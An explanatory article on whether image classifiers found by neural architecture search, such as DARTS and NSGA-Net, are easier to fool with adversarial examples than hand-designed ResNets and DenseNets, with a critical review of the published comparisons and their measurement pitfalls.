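# Adversarial robustness of neural architecture search: why automatically found networks can be easier to attack

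## How are networks found automatically, and how are they attacked?

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose the structure of a neural network, meaning its layers and the connections between them. For most of the history of deep learning, people made these choices by hand, and hand-designed networks such as ResNet and DenseNet are still the usual points of comparison. A search normally aims for high accuracy on ordinary inputs, and by that measure it works. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared networks from ten search methods with seven hand-designed networks, training them all the same way. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best searched network classified 76.8% of test images correctly, compared with 73.9% for the best hand-designed one. They also found that the searched networks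 were easier to attack.

An attack here means an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Research on these attacks developed separately from NAS and has its own vocabulary and history of mistakes. Judging whether a searched network is vulnerable takes some knowledge of both fields.

### What a search consists of

An early survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides the subject into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating how well a candidate performs. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a later survey of the same name, state the goal formally. Given a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted architectures, find the one that solves

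$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{val}(w^*(a), a), \quad \text{where } w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a).$$

$w$ stands for the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The search trains each candidate on the training images, then picks the one with the lowest loss on separate validation images. Because no term in this objective depends on altered images, the search can produce a network that resists attack only by accident.

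Common choices of the search space $\mathcal{A}$ contain from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ architectures. Most researchers search only for a cell, a small block of operations, and then stack copies of it in a fixed outline. The idea comes from hand-designed networks, which also tend to repeat one block many times. A cell found on small images usually transfers to large ones if the designer stacks more copies. However, this approach means that people have already fixed much of the network before the search begins. White and colleagues note that the popular DARTS search space holds about $10^{18}$ architectures whose accuracies differ rather little, which may be why sophisticated searches beat random picks by only a small margin. A trait that searched networks share may therefore come from the search space rather than the search method.

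The search strategy determines which candidates to try. Random search trains a handful of random picks and keeps the best. Evolutionary methods mutate good architectures and discard old or weak ones. In reinforcement learning, a second network proposes architectures and receives their validation accuracy as a reward. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning in 2017, running 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, and their results started the modern wave of NAS research.

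Scoring the candidates takes most of the computation. Full training gives the most reliable score, but a search may need thousands of scores. Some methods therefore train each candidate only briefly, while others use a training-free proxy, a formula that takes a few seconds to compute on an untrained network. The shortcut that changed the field most is the supernet, one large network that contains every candidate. At each position it has a layer for every permitted operation, and a candidate is a selection of those layers with their current weights.

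NAS-Bench-201, a small search space that *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) used for robustness tests, illustrates the saving. Its cell has six connections, each with five possible operations. A supernet needs 30 operations per cell to cover all $5^6 = 15{,}625$ candidates, of which 6,466 are distinct because some choices produce equivalent cells. With a sixth possible operation, the supernet would need 36 operations per cell to cover 46,656 candidates.

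However, weight sharing assumes that candidates rank in roughly the same order inside the supernet as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite evidence on both sides and conclude that it is hard to predict when this assumption will hold. They also note that the division into three parts does not fit supernet methods, because these methods search and score candidates at the same time.

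### DARTS, step by step

DARTS is the clearest case of that merger, and it matters here because many of the searched networks in later experiments come from DARTS or its descendants. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still builds its account of gradient-based search around DARTS. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) objected to the amount of compute earlier searches had needed to find a good image classifier, which was 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning or 3,150 with evolution. Those searches could only try one architecture after another. If the choice of architecture were a continuous quantity, gradient descent could adjust it as it adjusts weights.

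Liu and colleagues describe a cell as a graph. Each node is a feature map, the grid of numbers that a layer puts out, and each edge is an operation that turns one feature map into another. An image cell has seven nodes. Two are inputs, which come from the two preceding cells; four are intermediate; and one is the output, which joins the intermediate nodes together. Every intermediate node adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes:

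$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}(x^{(i)}).$$

That makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. Each edge has eight candidates: four kinds of convolution (which slides a small filter over the feature map), two kinds of pooling (which summarises neighbouring values by their maximum or average), the identity, and "zero", which means no connection. The identity, which most papers call a skip connection, passes its input on unchanged.

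During the search DARTS keeps all eight candidates on every edge and mixes their outputs. Each candidate $o$ has an adjustable score $\alpha_o$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x).$$

For example, an edge might have only three candidates: a convolution with score 1.0, a skip connection with score 0.5 and a pooling operation with score 0. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which sum to 5.37. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 (the total is 1.01 because of rounding). The edge's output is 0.51 times the convolution's output, plus 0.31 times the unchanged input, plus 0.19 times the pooled input. A small rise in the skip connection's score shifts the mixture smoothly towards it, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

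There are now two sets of numbers to learn, the weights $w$ inside the operations and the scores $\alpha$. DARTS fits them on different data. Liu and colleagues set aside half of the training images as a validation set and solve

$$\min_\alpha L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha), \quad \text{where } w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, \alpha).$$

When they removed this separation and adjusted both sets in alternation on all the data, the best resulting network had a test error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% from random search. They suspected that the scores had overfitted the training images.

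Taken literally, the two-level problem requires training the supernet to completion before every small change to the scores. DARTS replaces that inner training with a single step:

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \approx \nabla_\alpha L_{val}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the step. The algorithm then alternates: adjust the scores once using validation images, adjust the weights once using training images, and repeat. Nobody had proved that this converges, as Liu and colleagues admit. An even cruder version sets $\xi = 0$ and treats the current weights as if they were already the best ones. It reached 3.00% error against 2.76% for the one-step version, with a search cost of 1.5 GPU days instead of 4.

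At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network. On each edge it keeps the operation with the largest weight, excluding "zero". In the worked example, it keeps the convolution and discards the other half of the mixture. Each intermediate node then keeps only its two strongest incoming edges, which cuts the 14 edges to 8. Liu and colleagues then discard all the weights, stack 20 cells instead of the 8 used in the search, and train from scratch for 600 passes through the data, compared with 50 during the search. The final network therefore never existed in that form during the search. The original paper lists this gap between the mixture and the final network as a weakness, and much follow-up work tries to close it.

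Some of that work uses "robust" to mean reliable rather than resistant to attack. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), for example, is about making DARTS return good networks more consistently.

### How many tiny changes add up

Most experiments on searched networks and on attacks use the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour. CIFAR-100 has different images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is far larger and closer to real photographs, but attacks on it take much more computation, so researchers often use shrunken versions such as ImageNet32, which has 32-by-32 images, and ImageNet16-120, which has 16-by-16 images in 120 classes.

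Even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. An argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) depends on this number. A simple classifier might multiply each colour value by a weight, add up the results and choose between two classes by whether the total is above or below zero. In this example, some weights are 0.01 and the others are −0.01. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.031, a limit called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$.

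Changing one value by the full budget moves the score by only 0.0003. But if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all 3,072 changes move the score in the same direction, for a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. That flips every image whose score lies within 0.96 of the boundary. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. In general the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even though no single pixel changes more.

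Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. As a full account of deep networks this does not hold up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic about many small changes stands. So does the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

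$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether raising it would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget, in one step, in the direction that increases the loss.

### Stronger attacks, and training against them

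One step is often not enough. FGSM takes the slope at the original image and follows it to the edge of the budget, even if the loss has long since curved away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the slope again after each of many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the step size (unrelated to the scores in DARTS), and $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

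The same paper turned PGD into a defence. Standard training looks for weights that give a low loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Adversarial training attacks each batch of images with PGD, using the network's current weights, and then updates the weights on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps, each update needs roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. This extra computation is a large part of why adversarial training is awkward to combine with NAS.

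Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM examples, with good results against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, this training makes networks robust only to FGSM examples and not to PGD. Training against PGD works better but lowers accuracy on clean images. A wide ResNet scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Architecture mattered even in these early experiments, where very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

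### When the gradient misleads

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient to search for adversarial examples, so both fail when adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks that worked around the masking.

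They also described five warning signs of masked gradients. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, or an attack without access to the gradient may beat one that has it. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger budget may not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget may still leave some images correctly classified. Researchers proposing new defences soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of sound gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is not proof, because some cases of masking do not fit the list.

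Masking can occur without a deliberate trick by the designer. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it brings the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a real case, a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under a strong gradient attack on cross-entropy but 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

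That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to avoid tuning attacks by hand. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, so multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes the network to misclassify it.

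Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was larger than ten percentage points. The most extreme model had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under the full set of attacks. A network trained with plain adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, reached 44.04%, only three points below the reported figure. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

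### Reading a robust accuracy figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The figure means very little by itself. For example, in *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) trained NSGA-Net, a network found by automated search, in two ways and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack on NSGA-Net | After standard training | After adversarial training |
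|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 95.55% | 84.89% |
| FGSM | 39.73% | 64.93% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 50.75% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 47.13% |

After standard training, 20 steps of PGD reduce this architecture's accuracy to 0.00%. The 39.73% alone would therefore be misleading evidence of inherent robustness, meaning the resistance a network shows after standard training. The architecture also can't explain the rise from 0.00% to 50.75%, because it is the same in both columns. Comparing a searched network with a hand-designed one is therefore informative only if both had the same training and faced the same attack.

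Papers also need to state the attack budget, for a similar reason. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier can get right, so the attack used, FGSM, must have been too weak.

Percentages in different papers are also calculated over different sets of images. Valentim and colleagues include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Their 47.13% under AutoAttack is equivalent to about 40% of all test images.

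## Are automatically found networks easier to attack than hand-designed ones?

Two research groups have compared searched and hand-designed networks directly, and both concluded that the searched ones are easier to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), presented at a computer vision workshop in 2021, tested at least nine networks on each of four image collections. Pang and colleagues published their comparison at a security conference in 2022. All networks in the main comparisons had only standard training, so the results concern inherent robustness. The pattern is strong on CIFAR-10 but less consistent on larger images, and some of the published numbers are odd enough to limit the conclusions they can support.

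### Ten steps reverse the result of one

Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with FGSM and ten-step PGD (step size 2/255), changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The hand-designed networks were two ResNets, two DenseNets and VGG-16, an older, simpler stack of convolutions. The automatically found networks were DARTS, two of its descendants (P-DARTS and PC-DARTS), NSGA-Net (which comes from an evolutionary search) and ProxylessNAS (which searches directly on the target task).

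| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38% | 50.05% | 23.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.76% | 50.94% | 24.06% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| VGG-16 | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% |
| DARTS | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| P-DARTS | 97.12% | 58.67% | 9.31% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |
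| ProxylessNAS | 97.92% | 51.73% | 3.22% |

Under PGD, every hand-designed network tested is more accurate than every searched one. The weakest hand-designed network, VGG-16, is nine percentage points ahead of the best searched one, NSGA-Net. DARTS keeps 7.1% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for ResNet-18. Under FGSM, however, DARTS is more accurate than ResNet-18, at 58.5% to 52.4%.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also ran F-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. DARTS loses its lead under this attack and falls to 45.0%, the lowest of all ten networks. The slope at the original image therefore seems to predict the loss around it poorly, which would also explain why DARTS looks so robust under FGSM. Only the results for NSGA-Net and ProxylessNAS clearly support the paper's claim that searched networks win by a significant margin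 under F-FGSM too.

The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, but accuracies are lower. Under PGD, the five hand-designed networks have accuracies between 4.3% and 7.4%, and the four searched ones between 2.3% and 3.1%. NSGA-Net has the highest accuracy of the nine under FGSM (34.9%) and the lowest under PGD.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from architecture, because the networks were not all trained the same way. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could, and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. Their ResNet-18 reached only 63.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, and their ResNet-50 reached 73.1%. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet with the same recipe as their searched networks, and it reached 79.9%.

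The training recipe can greatly affect robustness. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, for a lightweight network called MobileNetV3. Its score under PGD rose from 11.4 to 21.6, and its clean accuracy also improved. They also found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, lowers robustness to the worst of several attacks in most cases. A ten-point difference between two networks trained with different recipes could therefore be due entirely to the recipes, not the architectures.

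The attack itself also has a problem. In an appendix, Devaguptapu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on others. This attacker knows less about the target and should do worse than one who runs PGD on it directly. Yet ResNet-18 kept 24.3% accuracy under the direct attack and only 9.6% under the transferred one. The same reversal appears for all five hand-designed networks and two of the five searched ones. Nearly all the accuracies under transfer lie between 8% and 14%, where guessing would give 10%, and they barely change with the network used to make the examples. Either the direct attack was weaker than it should have been, or something went wrong with the transferred images.

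### Flowers, ImageNet and the EfficientNet exception

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks become more robust than automatically found ones as the dataset grows or the task gets harder. Their PGD results don't fit this conclusion well, because the two kinds of network separate most clearly on the two CIFAR datasets and show no clear separation on the other two.

Flowers-102 is a small but difficult dataset of 8,189 photographs in 102 categories of flower. Devaguptapu and colleagues searched for new architectures on it instead of reusing those from CIFAR-10. VGG-16 had the highest accuracy under PGD attack, at 27.6%. DARTS came second of nine with 19.3%, ahead of both DenseNets and both ResNets. The other three searched networks took the last three places, so hand-designed networks still have the better average. But DARTS is the most studied of the searched networks,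 and its high rank weakens the claim that searched networks in general are easier to attack.

On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks lead only because of the DenseNets. Under PGD, DenseNet-169 kept 10.5% accuracy and DenseNet-121 kept 6.9%, followed by ProxylessNAS at 6.5%. PC-DARTS and ResNet-50 both kept about 4.7%. VGG-16, which ranked first on the flowers dataset, came last of the eleven networks at 1.6%. Without the two DenseNets, the hand-designed networks average 2.9% and the searched ones 4.3%. Under FGSM, all six searched networks beat both ResNets and VGG-16. The paper describes hand-designed models as more robust on ImageNet under every attack, which is true of DenseNet-169 but not of hand-designed models as a group.

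These ImageNet figures are top-5 scores, which count a network as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses. This is a more generous measure than the one used for CIFAR, which makes the low scores more striking. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, should be the stronger attack, and Devaguptapu and colleagues gave it ten random restarts. Yet every network scored higher under AutoPGD than under PGD. ResNet-18, for example, scored 2.4% under PGD and 21.7% under AutoPGD. One possible reason is that attack software often skips images that the network's first guess already gets wrong. If the correct label ranked second, the attack would leave the image unchanged, and the top-5 score would count it as correct. Whatever the reason, the AutoPGD column for ImageNet is not a reliable check on the PGD column.

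The largest exception is EfficientNet. An automated search found its base network, B0, and its designers then enlarged it into B1 through B7 using a formula that increases depth, width and image size together. On ImageNet, B4 kept 17.0% accuracy under PGD, well above DenseNet-169, and five of the eight versions beat every hand-designed network in the comparison. Devaguptapu and colleagues credit the scaling formula. Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because the unscaled B0 already kept 8.1%, more than any hand-designed network except DenseNet-169, with about a third of that network's parameters.

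Enlarging an EfficientNet does not reliably make it more robust either. In tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, accuracy under PGD attack rose unevenly up to B4, then dropped to 9.4% for B5. However, they kept all images at 224 by 224 pixels, although the larger versions expect larger images, and clean accuracy also dropped at B5. Tang and colleagues increased the image size with the network, trained all the networks the same way, and found that robustness fell with each increase in size, beginning with the smallest version. They suspect the larger images are the cause. Under attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value, they found that larger EfficientNets were more robust.

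### The same recipe for every network

Pang and colleagues trained every network for 600 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, which removes the main objection to the earlier comparison. Their ten searched networks are DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, which were also in the earlier comparison; NASNet and ENAS, found by reinforcement learning; AmoebaNet, found by evolution; three found by newer gradient-based methods; and one drawn at random from the search space. The seven hand-designed networks include ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and a wide ResNet. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 60-class version of ImageNet32.

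Their main test was a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The easy target was the class the network ranked second for the image, and the hard target was the class it ranked last. They ran PGD on 1,000 random test images with a budget of 8/255 and measured the share of attempts that reached the target.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against searched networks more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% in the hard case. DARTS was among the worst, with attack success rates of 100.0% and 86.7%. Hand-designed networks generally resisted the attack better on all three datasets, and their results varied more.

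PGD had only three steps in the easy case and seven in the hard one, with five random restarts. Three steps of 2/255 can change a colour value by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget. The success rates therefore measure how quickly the attack succeeds, and a network that withstands seven steps may well fail after twenty. Another experiment by Pang and colleagues supports this. They ran untargeted PGD, which counts any wrong answer as a success, at a range of budgets. The hand-designed networks were more robust throughout, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew, and the success rate against both groups approached 100%.

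Could hand-designed networks merely have gradients that are harder to follow? Pang and colleagues tried an attack called NES, which sees only the network's output probabilities. It adds random noise $u_j$ to the image, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and estimates the gradient from the differences:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{j=1}^{n/2} \big(f(x + \sigma u_j) - f(x - \sigma u_j)\big)\, u_j.$$

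If a noise pattern raises the probability of the target class and its opposite lowers it, the attack moves the image towards that pattern. Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $n = 400$ is the number of queries per step. On CIFAR-10 the searched networks were again easier to fool, especially in the hard case. This is evidence that the gap does not depend on access to the exact gradient. It only partly answers the question about masking, because NES still estimates a gradient and follows it. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, would have been a more independent check.

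Pang and colleagues also found that searched networks tend to fail on the same images. With a budget of 4/255 and the least likely class as the target, more than 300 of the 1,000 images led to successful attacks on seven searched networks, compared with fewer than 10 for seven hand-designed ones. The attacker made a new adversarial example for each network, so the overlap means that the same original images were easy starting points, not that one altered image fooled many networks.

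If the first figure refers to seven of ten searched networks and the second to all seven hand-designed ones, part of the contrast comes from the different group sizes. Suppose that each network, searched or hand-designed, was fooled by half of the images, independently of the others. About 8 images in 1,000 would then fool all seven hand-designed networks, while about 117 would fool exactly seven of the ten searched ones. The observed gap is larger, so a shared weakness still explains part of it.

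Closely related networks share weaknesses however they were designed. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarial examples made on a small DenseNet work well on a large one, and that the same holds for EfficientNet, even after standard training. The searched networks in the study by Pang and colleagues come from similar cell-based search spaces, whereas VGG and DenseNet have little in common. The searched networks' shared weaknesses may therefore be due more to their similar architectures than to automated search.

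### Evolved networks and a hidden factor of four

Most of the networks so far come from DARTS or similar methods. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) tested networks from two evolutionary searches instead. DENSER evolves the whole sequence of layers along with their settings, and allows no skip connections. NSGA-Net evolves networks to be accurate and need little computation. The researchers attacked one published DENSER network and four published NSGA-Net networks on CIFAR-10, with a wide ResNet as the only hand-designed comparison.

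The attacks used two kinds of budget. The usual one lets each colour value change by up to 8/255. The other, called an L2 budget, limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, to 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, so the L2 budget allows a smaller overall change, but the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels. The iterative attack in the table is PGD without the random start, except in the last row, where it is PGD with ten restarts.

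| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | DENSER | Largest NSGA-Net | Same NSGA-Net, budget applied after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 28.85% | 16.37% | 55.06% | 63.64% |
| 10 steps, 8/255 | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 12.70% |
| 50 steps, 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.96% |
| L2 budget of 0.5, 50 steps | 0.08% | 18.10% | 0.21% | 40.05% |

When the perturbation budget is measured on the original image, 50 steps of PGD reduce every network's accuracy to zero, whether it was hand-designed or evolved, so this test can't rank them. FGSM again makes the NSGA-Net networks look robust when they are not. Valentim and colleagues retrained one of the three smaller NSGA-Net architectures from scratch for their 2026 paper, and its accuracy also fell to 0.00% under PGD.

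The only surprising result is DENSER's 18.1% accuracy under the L2 attack, since the same network is the weakest under FGSM. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes could not explain it. All their attacks used the gradient, so gradient masking remains a possible explanation.

The last column of the table may matter most for the wider debate. Many networks first normalise their input by subtracting the average from each colour value and dividing by the standard deviation. For the NSGA-Net networks, this stretches the scale about fourfold, so a change of 8/255 in the original image becomes about 32/255 at the first layer. If the attacker applies the 8/255 limit after normalisation, the real change to the image is only about 2/255. The network then appears to keep 12.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack, when the correct figure is 0.02%. Awad and colleagues had the same problem with published ImageNet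 networks, some of which rescale images internally while others leave it to the user. They added a rescaling layer to every network that lacked one.

The inflated figures closely resemble those of Devaguptapu and colleagues, whose NSGA-Net kept 66.1% accuracy under FGSM and 11.1% under ten-step PGD. In the 2022 assessment, the three NSGA-Net networks with searched cells kept 61% to 64% under FGSM and 8% to 13% under PGD when the budget applied after normalisation, but 52% to 55% and almost nothing when it applied to the original image. The 23% to 26% that Devaguptapu and colleagues report for ResNets and DenseNets also seems too high for networks without adversarial training. A wide ResNet attacked with the same nominal budget and number of steps kept 0.02%.

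This is an inference from the numbers, and the two sets of networks differ in other ways. But it would fit the strange transfer results, and it would mean that the 2021 comparison actually used a budget of about 2/255. The ranking on CIFAR-10 could still be right, but it would describe how networks cope with much smaller changes than the paper states. Pang and colleagues also found the biggest differences with small changes.

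### From ten networks to a general claim

On CIFAR-10, all five searched networks ranked below all five hand-designed ones under PGD. This split would have a 1 in 252 chance if design method had no bearing on robustness and the ten networks were independent. They are not independent, because three of the searched networks belong to the DARTS family and the hand-designed ones include two ResNets and two DenseNets. Counting each family once leaves three on each side, which raises the chance of a perfect split to 1 in 20. Pang and colleagues include more networks, but theirs are also closely related. Testing more images would not help, because 1,000 images already make each success rate accurate to within about three percentage points, and the main uncertainty comes from which networks were sampled.

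Hand-designed networks also differ a lot in robustness. Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures on ImageNet, matching settings as far as possible. Two hand-designed networks, a wide ResNet and RepVGG-B3, have nearly the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, but at a budget of 0.5/255 the wide ResNet scored 36.6 under PGD and RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7. The ranking of architecture families also changed with the attack. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under FGSM.

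The line between searched and hand-designed networks is itself unclear. Tang and colleagues list EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 among networks from NAS in one passage and among their "human-designed" architectures in another. Both descriptions are defensible, because a search found part of each network and people designed the rest. The measured gap would change depending on which group EfficientNet was put in. DARTS networks are also partly hand-designed, since the search works only within an outline that people fixed beforehand. In one test, random cells from that same outline did better than the ones DARTS chose, which makes it harder to say where the weakness comes from.

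The evidence supports only the claim that, after standard training on small images, networks built from cells in DARTS-like search spaces fail under short iterative attacks sooner than ResNets and DenseNets do. Pang and colleagues used matched training, so the training recipe alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The sample is far too narrow to extend the claim to everything a search might produce, and the paper that first made the case includes a counterexample, EfficientNet.

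### Newer results, mostly with adversarial training

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in 2025 or 2026 with standard training, one recipe for all networks and a correctly measured budget. The newer data come mainly from adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures on ImageNet against attacks of 2/255 to test whether adversarially trained networks produce adversarial examples that transfer better, and found that they do. Several of these architectures were found wholly or partly by automated search. The scores below are ordinary top-1 accuracies, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 4/255.

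| Network | Origin | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNetMobile | searched cell | 5.3 | 56.70% | 11.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | hand-designed | 3.5 | 58.52% | 11.67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | searched | 5.3 | 64.66% | 13.59% |
| DenseNet-121 | hand-designed | 8.1 | 63.51% | 13.30% |
| ResNet-50 | hand-designed | 25.6 | 60.59% | 13.21% |
| NASNetLarge | searched cell | 88.9 | 63.53% | 18.99% |
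| ResNet-RS-152 | hand-designed | 86.8 | 67.58% | 19.00% |

Searched networks show no sign of being easier to attack here. NASNetLarge, whose cell comes from one of the ten search methods that Pang and colleagues found vulnerable, ties with a hand-designed network of the same size, although its clean accuracy is four points lower. At 5/255 it has the highest PGD score of all 36. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building robust vision models, likewise reports that EfficientNet-B3 has higher clean and robust accuracy than ResNet-50. It adds that no one has rigorously identified which structural differences are responsible.

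One small example shows how hard that is. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes noticed that the one NSGA-Net variant without squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which adjust the strength of each channel in a feature map, was less robust than the others, and suggested that the blocks might help. But in *EasyRobust*, adding such blocks to ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.34 points.

Pang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10. DARTS then performed about as well as the hand-designed networks, but DrNAS, another gradient-based search, still trailed them in both accuracy and robustness. These results don't refute the earlier ones for standard training, because robustness after one kind of training doesn't guarantee robustness after the other. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares the same small search space under both kinds of training, and warns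 that an architecture that looks robust after standard training may not be robust after adversarial training.

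## Why might a search favour networks that are easy to attack?

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness of searched networks to the practice of scoring candidates before they are fully trained. Most searches do this because training every candidate to completion takes too much computation. A candidate that learns quickly then gets a better score than a slower one, even if the two would end up equally accurate. Pang and colleagues argue that fast-learning networks tend to have a smooth loss and low gradient variance, which give an attacker reliable gradients.

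Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly argued that, in networks generally, nearly linear components are easy to attack for the same reason they are easy to train. If Pang and colleagues are right, a search goes further than human designers had in favouring networks that are easy to train but also easy to attack. There is good evidence that many searches favour networks that learn quickly. The evidence that fast learning causes the vulnerability is weaker, and some findings suggest the opposite.

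### What makes a network learn fast

A loss is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the weights change. Formally, there is a number $L$ such that

$$\|\nabla \ell(\theta) - \nabla \ell(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for any two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Here $\ell$ is the loss and $L$ is a bound on its curvature, so a smaller $L$ means a smoother loss. On a smooth loss, a direction that lowers the loss now will still lower it a few steps later.

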